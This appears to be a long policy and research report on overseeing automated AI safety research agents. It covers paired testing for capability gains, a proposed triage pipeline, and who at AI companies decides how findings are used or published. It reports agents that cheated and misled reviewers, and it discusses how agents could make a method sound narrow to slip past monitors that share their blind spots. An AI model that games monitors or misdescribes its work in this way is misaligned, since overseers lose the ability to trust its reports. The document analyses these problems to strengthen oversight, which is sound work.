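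The August gate already tested every model on the same questions, but its rule compares the two intervals as if the questions had been different. If the two models' results differed on 10% of questions, a paired test would have had an 80% chance of detecting a change of about 5 points on the 300 MMLU questions and about 6 points on each 200-question test. It would have needed no extra questions, and it would also have caught most of the larger IFEval losses. If a model loses 30 of the 200 prompts and gains 10, its score falls by 10 points, and chance would very rarely produce such an uneven split.

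More questions can't remove the noise from training. If a method's scores and a control model's scores both typically vary by 1.5 points between random seeds, detecting a 2-point difference between the two takes about nine training runs of each, even with unlimited questions. Nine runs at August's half an hour each are practical for a promising method, but doing this for all 1,601 methods would take over 7,000 processor-hours, not counting the controls.

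### False alarms across 1,601 methods

With a 2.5% false-alarm rate, 1,601 methods with no real gain would produce an average of about 40 flags on each benchmark, or 120 across the three. The actual count can differ from this average because every method for a given model is compared with the same baseline run. If that run scored low by chance, far more methods will appear to beat it.

Real gains would be hard to pick out among these false flags. Suppose 16 of the methods truly add 2 points on one benchmark. A test with 80% power would flag about 13 of them, along with 40 methods that add nothing, so about three out of four flags would be wrong. A stricter threshold helps, but cutting the expected false flags from 40 to 1 while keeping 80% power requires roughly twice as many questions per method.

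Testing only the flagged methods again on new questions requires less testing. At the same threshold, a second test of these 53 methods would leave about 10 of the real gains and 1 false one. The two tests together would miss about a third of the real gains, because each has to pass both. The second test also gives a less biased estimate of the size of each gain. Methods that pass the first test are disproportionately the ones that had good luck on it, so their first scores will tend to be too high.

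These calculations assume that a company wants to detect a 2-point gain on a small model, but it might reasonably decide that only gains of at least 5 points matter. The paired test would then need about 300 questions at 10% disagreement, the number the August gate already used for MMLU. A test of that size looks like the best starting point for August's searches, which trained thousands of small models cheaply, with a larger test for any result it flags.

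### Gains that don't appear in the scores

A gate can detect only gains that change a trained model's answers on its tests. The August tests have some narrow gaps. For example, the MMLU test measured only which letter the model would choose immediately, so it couldn't detect better step-by-step reasoning. Even a much larger set of benchmarks would miss other gains.

A method that reduces the compute needed for training may not change any score. For example, a capability gate would have had nothing to flag in the small data set that Claude Sonnet 5 wrote for Opus 4.8. Davidson and colleagues mention a second definition of the CEG that fits such cases better, based on how much less compute is needed to reach the same performance. If alignment training takes 1% of a model's total compute, eliminating almost all of it gives a CEG of only 1.01. If it takes 20%, the CEG is 1.25. This fraction matters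 more than the size of the saving within alignment training, so a claimed 15,000-fold efficiency gain is a poor guide to a method's effect on the whole training run. Neither CEG figure includes savings in researchers' time, which could be larger.

Some gains appear only in larger models. Asking a model to reason step by step helped large models more than small ones, and small versions of Toolformer, a model trained to use a calculator and a search engine, had difficulty learning to use their tools. August's tests on larger models covered safety, and a capability test on the same models would still have been limited to sizes well below a frontier model. A company can reduce the uncertainty by testing three or four model sizes and looking for a trend, though a technique that has no effect at those sizes could still work on a much larger model.

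Finally, a finding may be useful only together with others. Davidson and colleagues suspect that techniques usually overlap, so two methods with a CEG of 5 each would give less than 25 when combined. But techniques can also strengthen each other. AlphaCode's developers added six techniques, one after another, to a 1-billion-parameter model for competitive programming. The first moved the share of problems solved from 6.7% to 6.6%, the third lowered it from 7.7% to 6.8%, and the fourth raised it to 10.6%. Because the order was fixed, we can't tell from these results whether the fourth would have worked as well without the earlier ones. A gate that tested each addition separately would have rejected the first and third.

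Testing every combination of methods soon takes too much compute. The roughly 150 methods from one August team form 11,175 pairs, which would take about 5,600 processor-hours to train at half an hour each. All 1,601 methods form nearly 1.3 million pairs. A company can therefore test only the combinations that someone already has a reason to suspect, and finding those requires reading what the methods do.

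## Sorting results automatically before people review them

One person could read the August study's 1,601 method papers in about ten working weeks, but each team of agents finished its search in two days or less. A company that ran such searches all year would need triage, which means sorting findings by how much review and restriction each one needs, to decide what people should read first. No company appears to have published a system for triaging findings by capability relevance. The August study has several of the necessary parts, though Chen and colleagues built them to catch cheating and keep the research readable.

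### The parts that already exist

August's short method papers include at least five references and a declaration that the agent followed the rules. The system freezes each paper before the agent sees any result, then posts it unchanged next to the score, so the agent can't invent a justification afterwards. Freezing the paper would also help triage, because the method's safety score couldn't influence a classifier that reads the frozen text.

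Two monitors examine the method before training begins. One checks the code for forbidden shortcuts. The other compares the code with the paper, and rejects the method if the two differ materially or if the paper leaves out something a reader would need to repeat the run. If the agent edits the code after approval, the evaluator will not score the method until the monitors have approved the new version.

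Another monitor searches the agents' full logs after the run. The logs are too long for a model to read at once, so the monitor splits each log into chunks, summarises each chunk and rates it for suspicion from 1 to 5. It then summarises the summaries until only one is left. If any chunk is rated 4 or higher, the monitor flags the whole log, and Claude Opus 4.8 reads it in full to confirm the cheating. Chen and colleagues got their count of 39 methods, or 2.4%, this way. They report no error rates for any of the monitors, so the true number could be higher.

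Finally, a model labels each method by family. For each alignment failure, an agent listed seven to ten families from published research. Chen and colleagues used the labels to measure how varied the agents' ideas were.

Checking for capability relevance would mostly mean giving the same machinery a different question.

### How a triage pipeline could work

| Stage | What the August system does | What triage could add |
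|---|---|---|
| Proposal | Freezes the method paper | Scores for generality and novelty |
| Code | Checks it against the rules and the paper | A score for ease of transfer |
| Result | Rejects large losses of capability | A flag for capability gains |
| Logs | Searches for cheating | A search for useful side discoveries |
| Sorting | Labels methods by family | A decision to release, review or hold |

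Everything in the right-hand column is a proposal. The classifier would start with the method paper and score how general the method is. One test is to replace "sycophancy" with "coding errors" throughout the paper and see whether the training procedure still makes sense.

The triage system would then score novelty, since there is little point in restricting something that is already public. It could use the novelty judges from the August study, which search the web for earlier work, name the papers they compare against, and score only the core training mechanism, ignoring standard components. But novelty scores may be too low. *Language Models Make New Research Sound Old* (2026) tested 22 models on whether a research question had already been studied, and found that they make new research sound old. A triage system with that bias would release new findings because it mistook them for old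 ones.

A method's code shows how easily another team could adopt it. In August, ease of adoption would have done little to distinguish the methods, because each was a self-contained program that trains a model and returns the new weights. It would matter more for a finding about a model's internals, which might take months of engineering to use. Benchmark tests would measure the size of the gain where they can detect it.

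The logs need a separate search because agents don't turn every useful discovery into a method. In August, one agent wrote up on-policy distillation in the shared literature survey, where a classifier that read only method papers would have missed it. The classifier should therefore also read the survey and the memory files that agents keep between sessions.

The system would then put each finding in one of three classes:

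- release: other agents and researchers can use it immediately
- review: it stays off the shared forum until a person has read it
- hold: only a few named people can open it until the company decides what to do

People would read everything in the last two classes, any finding on which two classifiers disagreed, and a random sample of the releases.

Two of August's winning methods show how this sorting might work. The best method against deception trains on pairs of examples that differ only in whether they contain a true or a false statement, so the model has to learn to correct falsehoods without contradicting everything it reads. Matched pairs are a general idea, but 55% of the August methods used them and this version is specific to honesty, so the system would probably release it. The best method against sycophancy steers a copy of the model and trains the original to match it. That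 could work for many other behaviours, and August's capability tests were too small to detect a modest gain, so the system should send it to a person.

Family labels could save reviewers much of the reading, because they could study one example from a family closely and then check only what each variant changes. Of the sycophancy methods, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, and 95% of the power-seeking methods used preference optimisation, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers. However, the families come from published research, so a new kind of method, which most needs a separate look, might be given the label of the most similar existing family.

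### How accurately models classify research

No published study appears to measure how well language models pick out capability-relevant findings from safety research. The closest evidence comes from related tasks, where models do best when they only have to recognise a paper's topic.

Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, mapped research for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. They had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash summarise each title and abstract in one sentence, then classify the summary. The model found all the papers about developing large language models in their test sample, and 88% of the papers it flagged were relevant. For chip design and manufacturing, it found 73% of the relevant papers, and 86% of its flags were correct. *An LLM agent for end-to-end computational materials discovery*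 (2026) reports a finer-grained test in which five models sorted 236 papers into 16 research domains. The models were right 72–80% of the time, compared with 48% for a keyword search.

Two larger projects used models to separate safety papers from other machine learning papers. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers 55,794 conference papers, and Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, covers 69,290. Both are poor templates for triage because they give each paper exactly one main class, so a safety paper that would also help a capability team is recorded only as safety.

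Silva calls the definitions the main design decision, because they, not the model, determine what counts as safety. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes how CSET staff began developing their safety classifier by labelling articles by hand and revising the definition several times. A company would probably have to do the same for "capability-relevant", because its researchers are unlikely to agree at first on what the term means.

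Deciding whether a paper is relevant to capabilities means judging what it could lead to, which is harder than recognising its topic. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* was meant to score each paper's relevance to existential risk, which takes the same kind of judgement, but models were poor at this and even people sometimes contradicted one another.

Biosecurity offers a closer parallel. In *The Biosecurity Blind Spot*, Sharma, Singh and colleagues (2026) searched 52,713 biology preprints for dual-use research, which is work that could help people do harm as well as good. A keyword search kept 2,361 of them. GPT-4.1 then read the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent and scored each preprint from 0 to 5 on 17 criteria. It did this three times, reordering the criteria each time. The system flagged the 232 preprints that averaged at least 3 on at least one criterion.

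Nobody knows how many of those flags were right, because human experts haven't checked them on a large scale. Sharma and colleagues did measure how consistent the model's scores were, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Consistency ranged from 0.33 to just under 0.80, and nine of the 17 criteria fell below 0.67, the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. The team had written the two least consistent criteria itself, as a company would have to do for capability relevance. Scores also depended on the model. GPT-4.1 gave the screened preprints an average of 1.16, while OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss-120b gave them 0.19, so a threshold of 3 would be far stricter with one model than with the other.

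The keyword stage is another weakness, because no later stage checks what it discards. Sharma and colleagues scored 500 of the discarded preprints and found an average of only 0.02 per criterion. Across 17 criteria, that still adds up to 170 points, enough for as many as 56 of the preprints to reach 3 on one criterion. A triage system for safety findings should probably skip keywords and have a model read everything, since reading 1,601 short papers takes little compute.

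Flagging a paper for a high score on any one criterion also produces more false alarms as the number of criteria grows. If each of 17 criteria independently flagged 1% of harmless papers, about 16% of harmless papers would get at least one flag. With four criteria, the figure would be about 4%.

### Why most flags could be wrong

As with the benchmark tests, most flags can be false if relevant findings are rare. Suppose that 3% of the 1,601 August methods, or 48, are capability-relevant. A classifier with 90% sensitivity finds 43 of them and misses 5. If it also wrongly flags 5% of the other 1,553, it adds 78 false flags. Only 43 of the 121 flags, or 36%, would then be correct.

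These numbers are illustrative, and the assumption that 3% of methods are relevant matters as much as the classifier's accuracy. With the same classifier, 15% of the flags would be correct if only 1% of methods were relevant, and 67% would be correct if 10% were.

A threshold that produces fewer false flags also produces more misses. The first and third rows below use made-up but plausible error rates for the same classifier. Reading times are based on fifteen minutes per paper.

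| Threshold | Sensitivity | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Missed | Flags that are right | Reading time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 70% | 1% | 34 | 16 | 14 | 68% | 12 hours |
| Middle | 90% | 5% | 43 | 78 | 5 | 36% | 30 hours |
| Lenient | 98% | 20% | 47 | 311 | 1 | 13% | 89 hours |

The strict threshold's flags are right most often, but it misses almost three times as many findings as the middle threshold. Misses usually matter more for triage, because a false flag wastes a quarter of an hour, while a miss could put a valuable training method on a forum that every agent can read.

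A company can set the threshold by comparing the harm of missing a relevant finding with the reviewer time spent on irrelevant ones. If missing a relevant finding does as much harm as wasting 25 hours of a reviewer's time, a fifteen-minute review is worthwhile for any finding with at least a 1% chance of being relevant. The 1,480 methods left unflagged at the middle threshold have an average chance of about 0.3%, so by this rule most of them aren't worth reading. The lenient threshold still saves more than three-quarters of the 400 hours needed to read everything, and it seems the safer choice for a single search of this size.

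Error rates measured on one collection of papers may not hold for another. *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering Systematic Reviews?* (2026) describes a 2024 test in which models chose relevant papers for two literature reviews. GPT-4 found 81% of the relevant papers for the first review and wrongly kept 0.4% of the irrelevant ones. For the second, it found 88% and wrongly kept 14.5%. In the August example, the first false-positive rate would produce 6 false flags and the second would produce 225. Models newer than GPT-4 may be more consistent, but a company would still have to measure its classifier on its own agents' findings.

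Measuring the misses takes a lot of work because they are so rare. In the middle row, 5 of the 1,480 unflagged methods are relevant. A reviewer who read 300 of the unflagged methods at random, which would take 75 hours, would have about a one-in-three chance of finding none of the 5. Finding none would also not be very reassuring, because there could still be as many as 13 relevant methods among the 1,480.

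Planting test cases would take less work and would still measure the classifier's sensitivity. Researchers could rewrite 50 techniques known to improve capability as August-style method papers about safety, mix them in with the real ones and count how many the classifier flags. If the sensitivity were 90%, 50 cases would measure it to within about 8 percentage points. The classifier might recognise famous techniques from its training data, though, so recent or unpublished ones would make a fairer test.

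### Misleading descriptions and shared mistakes

A classifier that relies on the method paper relies on the agent's own account of its work. Some of the August agents that Chen and colleagues caught cheating had tried to mislead the reviewer about what they were doing. Triage could give agents a new reason to mislead, because a flag would delay a method or keep it off the forum, making it harder for agents to raise a score.

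Comparing the paper with the code makes outright lies harder, but a description can be accurate and still make a general method sound narrow. One safeguard would be to have one classifier score only the code and another only the paper, and send the method to a person if the scores differ. Chen and colleagues also caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection, so August's results are weak evidence about agents that are.

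Honest mistakes may be harder to deal with. Bowkis and colleagues argue that AI systems with the same weights and training data will tend to make the same errors, and that training on human approval leaves behind the errors that people are least likely to notice. Their argument is about safety assessments and they didn't measure the effect, but it applies just as well here. In August, Claude Opus 4.8 powered both the agents and the monitor that checked their code. If an agent doesn't realise that its method would also improve coding, its paper won't mention coding, and a classifier built on the same model may overlook it for the same reason.

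A second classifier helps less if it makes the same mistakes as the first. Suppose two classifiers each miss 10% of relevant findings. If their mistakes are independent, both miss only 1% of the findings, or less than one of the 48. If the second repeats 60% of the first one's misses, both miss 6%, or about three.

Using several different models should help. *Beyond human gold standards* describes a system in which several small open models label medical abstracts, for example by whether the treatment is a drug. The system accepts a label when enough models agree and sends uncertain cases to a person. It was more than 95% accurate, but the task has clear answers, and models from different developers still learn from much of the same text. A company can also run small open models for triage on its own computers, without sending sensitive findings to a competitor.

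Human reviewers also miss things, and Bowkis and colleagues warn that they will catch fewer mistakes when they have to review a lot of AI-generated work quickly. A reviewer who has learned that two flags in three are false may also start approving flagged results without checking them carefully. Planting a few test cases in the queue would show whether this was happening.

### Findings that matter only in combination

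Sorting findings one at a time will miss those that are useful only together. Suppose one agent reports that steering a model in a certain direction makes it check its work more often but slows it down too much to be practical. Another agent finds a way to train the effects of steering into a model permanently, using little compute. A classifier could reasonably release each finding, but together they might let a capability team build a model that makes fewer errors without running more slowly.

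The classifier could compare each new finding with a summary of earlier ones and check whether it fills a gap, such as by fixing a drawback that another agent has reported. This would catch some pairs of findings, but larger combinations would be much harder to find. Bowkis and colleagues raise a similar problem with uncertainty in research, where a group of papers can depend on one another even though no two of them do.

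One proposal is to have an agent periodically condense a large body of research into a few new papers, and to score these papers by how well another agent can use them to predict the original conclusions. The papers would help reviewers notice combinations of results, but they would also be an excellent starting point for anyone who wanted to use the research to advance capabilities.

### When the list of flags becomes a guide

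The list of flagged findings has the same drawback, and improving the classifier makes a leak of the list more damaging. In the middle row of the table, someone who obtained all 1,601 papers would have to read about 33 to find each relevant one, but fewer than three if they also had the list of 121 flags. The strict threshold makes the list an even better guide, because two-thirds of its entries are relevant.

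The classifier's explanations would add to the risk, since they would describe how each method could raise capability. Published screening projects already face this problem. Sharma and colleagues illustrate their system with a real preprint and list the dual-use categories it triggered, which helps readers understand the screening method but also points them to the preprint. The risk in that case may be small because the preprint was already public, which would not be true of a company's unpublished findings.

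The company's own capability researchers may be the people most likely to misuse the list of flagged findings, and they would already have access to it if it were kept in a shared folder. A company could store the flags separately from the findings, record who opens them and delete the explanations once a reviewer has made a decision. It could also avoid ranking the findings by usefulness, because reviewers only need to know which ones to read.

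The random sample also offers some protection. If the company added 300 unflagged papers to the same queue without marking which papers were flagged, only about 10% of the entries would be relevant instead of 36%. Reviewers would have 75 more hours of reading, but the company needs some of that reading anyway to find out what its classifier misses.

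## Who decides what happens to a finding inside an AI company

A classifier can put a finding on hold, but a person has to decide what happens next. Suppose an agent working on sycophancy discovers a new way to correct mislabelled training examples. The method reduces sycophancy, and in a paired test it also appears to add 2 points on a maths benchmark. The company has four decisions to make, and no AI company appears to have published a rule about who makes them.

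| Decision | What happens if nobody decides | Who could decide |
|---|---|---|
| Who may read the finding | Everyone with access to the agents' forum can read it | The researcher running the agents, or the safety team |
| Whether other agents may build on it | They can start within minutes | The safety team |
| Whether product training may use it | Any team that has read it can try it | The safety team, research leadership or the chief executive |
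| Whether it leaves the company | It stays inside until someone asks to publish | Research leadership, the chief executive or the board |

The first two decisions have to be quick. The August searches lasted two days at most, so a weekly committee would usually miss an entire search. Mistakenly sharing a finding with agents is easier to undo than sharing it with people, because a company can delete a post and clear the agents' memory files, but it can't make employees forget the finding. Decisions about product training can wait for a meeting, because companies plan large training runs well in advance.

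None of the possible decision-makers is ideal. The researcher understands the method best but may want the credit for publishing it. A board can weigh the public interest, but its members may not be able to judge whether a 2-point gain is real. Outside evaluators and governments benefit less from a stronger model, but they depend on the company to tell them about the finding.

Reviewers' time also limits who can decide. If five people each spent half an hour on every one of the 121 flags in the earlier triage example, they would spend about 300 hours in total. If one person first removed the false alarms, the remaining 43 findings would take the five about 110 hours.

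### What the companies' frameworks cover

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a frontier safety framework, a set of rules for handling dangerous capabilities in their most advanced models. None of these frameworks appears to assign responsibility for deciding what happens to a research finding.

Since February 2026, Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has required Risk Reports, which estimate the risk from all the company's deployed models. In April, Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside review of these reports and to approve the reviewers. The trustees are supposed to hold no shares in the company, which would make them good judges of a hard case. But their new powers cover reports about models, not individual research findings. In a 2023 online discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit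 Trust*, one commenter doubted that the Trust would be a meaningful check.

The policy also has a threshold for AI research, which Anthropic's models would cross if they doubled the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. The label-correction method would contribute a little to that progress, but nobody would have to examine it separately. An older Anthropic document, from October 2024, is more relevant because it described non-binding security plans that included limits on which employees could see training techniques. The limits were meant to prevent theft, but the same permissions could keep a held finding from the product team once someone had the authority to order it.

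Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, published in April 2025, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leaders accept or reject the recommendations, and a board committee oversees those decisions. In August 2026, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the framework, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. That month it also dissolved its Preparedness team and moved the team's duties to other groups, according to a summary of press reports in OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026).

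OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use, and another before its release. Those reviews cover the model and its safeguards. Sharing a method between research teams doesn't move a model to a new stage, so it wouldn't trigger either review.

OpenAI's board might still be able to take up such a case. According to the OpenAI Foundation, the board's Safety and Security Committee governs safety and security practices across the company. The campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026) points out that, under agreements with two state attorneys general, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when they make safety and security decisions. If restricting a finding counts as such a decision, which nobody seems to have tested, the directors couldn't weigh the lost revenue.

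Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) leaves the decision on releasing a risky model to an unnamed "appropriate governance function". Google's *AI Responsibility Update 2026* (2026) names some of the bodies involved. A Launch Review forum approves model releases, and a council of senior managers and Alphabet board members complements it. An outside analysis, *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, calls the framework's governance section thin and criticises its reliance on internal judgement.

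After training, Google's staff compare new versions of a model with the last one they fully assessed, looking for meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance. A 2-point gain from better labels would probably go unnoticed among dozens of other changes. If a model has reached one of the framework's thresholds for AI research ability, Google requires deployment safeguards before release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development, which would include adding the label-correction method to the next training run.

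Google DeepMind's *Responsibility & Safety* describes a Responsibility and Safety Council, co-chaired by the chief operating officer and the vice-president for responsibility, that evaluates research and projects as well as models. The council is the most natural body at any of the three companies to decide whether one team may use another team's method, but there appears to be no public case of it doing so.

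### Publication review

Companies have said more about publishing research than about using it internally. In its 2023 statement *Core Views on AI Safety*, Anthropic wrote that it generally doesn't publish capability research because it doesn't want to speed up AI progress. It does want other companies to copy its safety work. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, describes this as part of the company's original strategy.

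The two policies conflict when a finding is both alignment and capability research. Anthropic's staff would have a reason to publish the label-correction method if they classified it as alignment research and a reason not to if they classified it as capability research, so whoever classifies a finding largely decides whether it is published. Anthropic published the April and August methods, but does not seem to have explained who approved their publication or whether anyone considered spillover into capabilities.

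Google DeepMind has made its review of research papers stricter to protect its competitive position, according to staff who spoke to the Financial Times. The newspaper reported in April 2025 that the company had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI, and that researchers had to persuade several colleagues before they could publish.

That motive makes publication review less useful for limiting spillover. A reviewer who wants to protect a commercial lead will keep the label-correction paper secret but welcome the product team's use of the method. Publication review decides only whether a finding leaves the company, and strict review may even make internal use more attractive, because competitors won't have the method.

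### Evaluators, audits and whistleblowers

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to that of employees. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made a matching pledge, according to Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started*. Anthropic began in October with six people from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models.

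The terms of METR's access affect which research findings it can learn about. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* (2026) reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic thinks evaluators' access should extend to how it trains its models. METR could therefore probably learn about a label-correction method, which changes the training data, but it might not learn about an architectural change such as gated attention.

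METR can publish its views on Anthropic's practices without the company's approval, but Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories. METR may publicly challenge a redaction as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted information. Disputes seem likely, because Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives training information as an example of what is too commercially sensitive to share publicly, and a source told Reuters that intellectual property has been a sticking point between evaluators and AI companies.

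This kind of access can help evaluators check a company's reasoning. For the *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR staff read a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public report, and Anthropic answered more than two dozen of their questions. But Amodei describes the evaluators' main job as checking that a company keeps its safety commitments. If Anthropic has made no commitment about research findings, METR can describe what happened to a finding but can't report a breach.

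The other outside checks have the same gap. Companies that signed the White House accord in September pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the accord is voluntary, and agreeing to work with them doesn't settle what they examine. Audits such as those in Illinois's SB 315 could cover the decision about a finding only if the rules being audited covered it. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* lists California's and New York's laws and the EU AI Act among the laws that build on the companies' own frameworks, so the frameworks' focus on models can carry over into the law.

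California's law protects employees who assess critical safety risks if they report a breach of the law or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. It would not protect an employee who reported only a 2-point gain in mathematics. Anthropic also has an internal channel where staff can ask informally about possible violations of its policy, but this too applies only if a policy covers the finding.

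A company could close much of this gap with one sentence in its framework, such as a promise that no training team will use a held finding without a recorded decision. Evaluators and auditors could then check the records, and an employee who saw the product team using the method anyway could report a violation. In his November essay, Amodei goes further by proposing legal speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their successors without people. Such a limit might give regulators a reason to ask which findings went into a model, though he presents his proposals only as an early outline.

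### How biologists review dual-use research

Biology has had formal rules for this type of decision for more than a decade. A US government policy, in force from 2015 until a broader one replaced it in 2025, required lead scientists to notify their institution if a project used any of 15 listed pathogens and toxins. A review committee then checked whether the work could produce one of seven listed effects, such as making a vaccine less effective, and whether the results could be directly misused to cause serious harm. If both were true, the institution had 90 days to send its government funder a draft plan for reducing the risk.

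The committee needed at least five members with relevant expertise. Anyone who was involved in the project or had a direct financial interest in it had to step aside, except to answer questions. An AI company would find the rule on financial interests hard to copy, because most of its employees hold shares or options whose value depends on its models, and a strict version would exclude them. Anthropic's outside evaluators could meet the rule, since its conditions bar them from holding equity in the company.

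The biology rules had well-known weaknesses. They relied on scientists to report their own projects, and their list of agents had obvious gaps. In 2018, a Canadian team reported making horsepox, a relative of the smallpox virus, from mail-order DNA fragments. Horsepox wasn't on the list, and a private company had paid for the work.

Review could also come too late. In late 2011, a US advisory board asked two journals to leave out key details of experiments that had made H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. One of the teams had already described its results at a conference. The board reversed its position in March 2012 after seeing revised papers, by 12 votes to 6 in the more controversial case. The experiments were finished and many people knew the results, so the only decision left was how much to print.

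AI companies could avoid some of these problems. An automated classifier can refer a finding even if the researcher doesn't, and it can look for general usefulness instead of matching a list of topics. The August system already requires a written proposal before each experiment, so a reviewer could act before any result exists. But a biosafety committee has an easier job in one respect, because its members rarely benefit from the misuse they are trying to prevent, while a company's own product team benefits from spillover.

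### A veto, a joint decision or leadership control

The argument for giving the safety team a veto over product use is that the team ran the agents, knows what the method does, and paid for the discovery from its budget. A veto would also remove the worry that raising a concern will achieve nothing.

But safety researchers have interests too. They may want their method used in the company's flagship model because that would prove their work matters, or they may approve a doubtful use in return for more computing power. A team competing for influence could also block a harmless method. And a veto provides very little protection if the chief executive can replace whoever holds it.

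A joint decision includes the people who know how valuable the method would be to the product. But if a training lead reads the full method in order to vote on it, the finding has already leaked. The safety team could instead describe the size of the effect, the cost and the evidence, and withhold the method until the vote. That would be enough for many decisions, although a skilled researcher might guess the method from that description.

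The rule for disagreements matters as much as who has a vote. Suppose the safety lead and the training lead each approve 20% of harmful uses and block 20% of worthwhile ones by mistake, and their mistakes are independent:

| Rule | Harmful uses that go ahead | Worthwhile uses that go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| The safety lead decides alone | 20% | 80% |
| Both must approve | 4% | 64% |
| Either can approve | 36% | 96% |

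These error rates are made up, and the training lead's judgement is unlikely to be so neutral. If the training lead approves everything, requiring both approvals gives the same results as a safety veto, while requiring only one lets every use go ahead. A joint decision therefore protects against spillover only if a finding stays on hold when the two disagree.

The case for letting leaders decide is that only they can see everything that matters, including rivals' progress, the company's finances and the safety benefits of a stronger position. They are also accountable for the outcome, which a committee often isn't. But they have the strongest commercial reason to approve a capability gain. Amodei is unusually open about this. He believes Anthropic is better able to move the industry towards safer practices when it leads, and admits that being ahead also accelerates the field. Someone who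 sincerely believes this could approve almost any capability gain as good for safety.

A mixed arrangement looks better than any of the three alone. The safety team could control who reads a finding and which agents may build on it, since those decisions are quick and mostly concern its own work. Using a finding in a product could require both leads to agree. The chief executive could break a deadlock, but only in writing, with a copy to the board's safety committee. This wouldn't stop a determined chief executive, but the committee would see any pattern in these decisions and could act on it.

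### Running the agents in a separate organisation

Some safety researchers would rather avoid the conflict by running the agents in an organisation that has no frontier model and no product training team. Its staff could then decide whether to share a finding with outside researchers without an in-house capability team waiting to use it. Supporters also expect such an organisation to help independent researchers automate their own projects, which AI companies have less reason to do.

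The usual objection to doing this research outside AI companies is that it needs the best models and a lot of computing power, so people who want to work on it should join a company's safety team. Supporters reply that outsiders get good models early enough and that building the system around them is harder. One advocate thought that could take over two years, which now looks too pessimistic because outsiders can start from the system Anthropic open-sourced in August. A charity could also afford a search like the one in April.

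Access is a bigger problem at the end of the research than at the beginning. Wen and colleagues could try label correction on Claude Sonnet 4.0 only because they had access to Anthropic's production training system. An outside group would have to ask a company to run that test, and the company would then have the method. The same is true of any safety finding meant to protect a frontier model, because someone at a frontier company eventually has to train with it.

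Separation would still change who decides. The outside group could choose when to hand over a method and on what terms, perhaps after the company agreed to use it only for alignment training. It could also withhold any findings that turned out to help capability but not safety. Someone like METR would have to work inside the company to check that it kept the agreement. The outside group would have its own conflicts of interest, especially if it depended on donations from AI companies or discounted access to their models.

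### One finding from flag to decision

Under the mixed arrangement, the label-correction method might go through the company like this.

The classifier holds the method as soon as the agent submits it. A safety researcher on duty reads the paper the next morning and sees that nothing in the procedure is specific to sycophancy. She lets the five agents on that problem keep using it, since stopping them would slow safety progress, but keeps it off forums that other teams can read. If nobody had been on duty, the agents would have lost a day of a two-day search, so a company that adopts this rule has to pay for weekend cover.

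Over the next week, her colleagues retrain the model with several seeds and test it on new questions. The maths gain shrinks to 1.5 points. They write a one-page description for the training lead that gives the gain, the cost and the model sizes but omits the recipe. He asks to use the method for the reward model behind the company's coding product. The safety lead approves the method only for alignment training, so the coding request stays on hold.

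The training lead appeals. The chief executive could reasonably approve or refuse the request, but she has to write down her reasons and send them to the board's committee. METR's staff can read the file but shouldn't have a vote, because they would later have to evaluate a decision they had helped to make. If she approves the request, the record will show that a safety finding went into a product, how large the gain was and who objected.

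Without these extra rules, the training lead could have read the method on the forum on the first day and tried it that afternoon. None of the three published frameworks clearly requires a review until a model trained with the method is ready for its next safety assessment. By then, it might have been impossible to tell what the method had contributed.

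## Choosing between publication, limited sharing and withholding

If the chief executive refuses to let the coding team use the label-correction method, the company still has to decide who outside the company may see it. It has options between publishing everything and saying nothing.

| Option | What outside safety researchers get | What capability developers elsewhere learn |
|---|---|---|
| Full publication | The method, code and results, which they can check and build on | Everything |
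| Publication without the capability-relevant detail | A safety result they can't reproduce | That the approach works, and roughly where to look |
| Delay | Everything, but late | Everything, but late |
| Sharing with named safety teams | Full access for a few groups and nothing for the rest | Nothing, unless someone leaks it or a team passes it to colleagues who train models |
| Silence | Nothing, so they may repeat the work | Nothing, until they find it themselves |

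Leaving out details protects less than it seems to. If the company reports that correcting labels reduced sycophancy but omits how it estimated the labelling errors, safety researchers can't check the claim, while a competent capability team still knows which experiment to try. The company could instead publish the whole method but omit the gain in mathematics. Safety researchers could then use the method, but they would be misled about its side effects, and anyone who ran a maths benchmark might find the gain anyway.

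A company can widen access to a discovery later but can't undo sharing it, which is a reason to start with a small audience. Other safety researchers lose time while they wait for access, so the delay is worthwhile only if something useful happens in the meantime, such as a test on a larger model.

### Hobbhahn and Chan's case-by-case test

*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* (Hobbhahn and Chan, 2023) argues that no general rule can settle whether to publish. Its test compares how easily a piece of work advances alignment with how much it could advance capability. The test applies to any safety finding, not only to interpretability.

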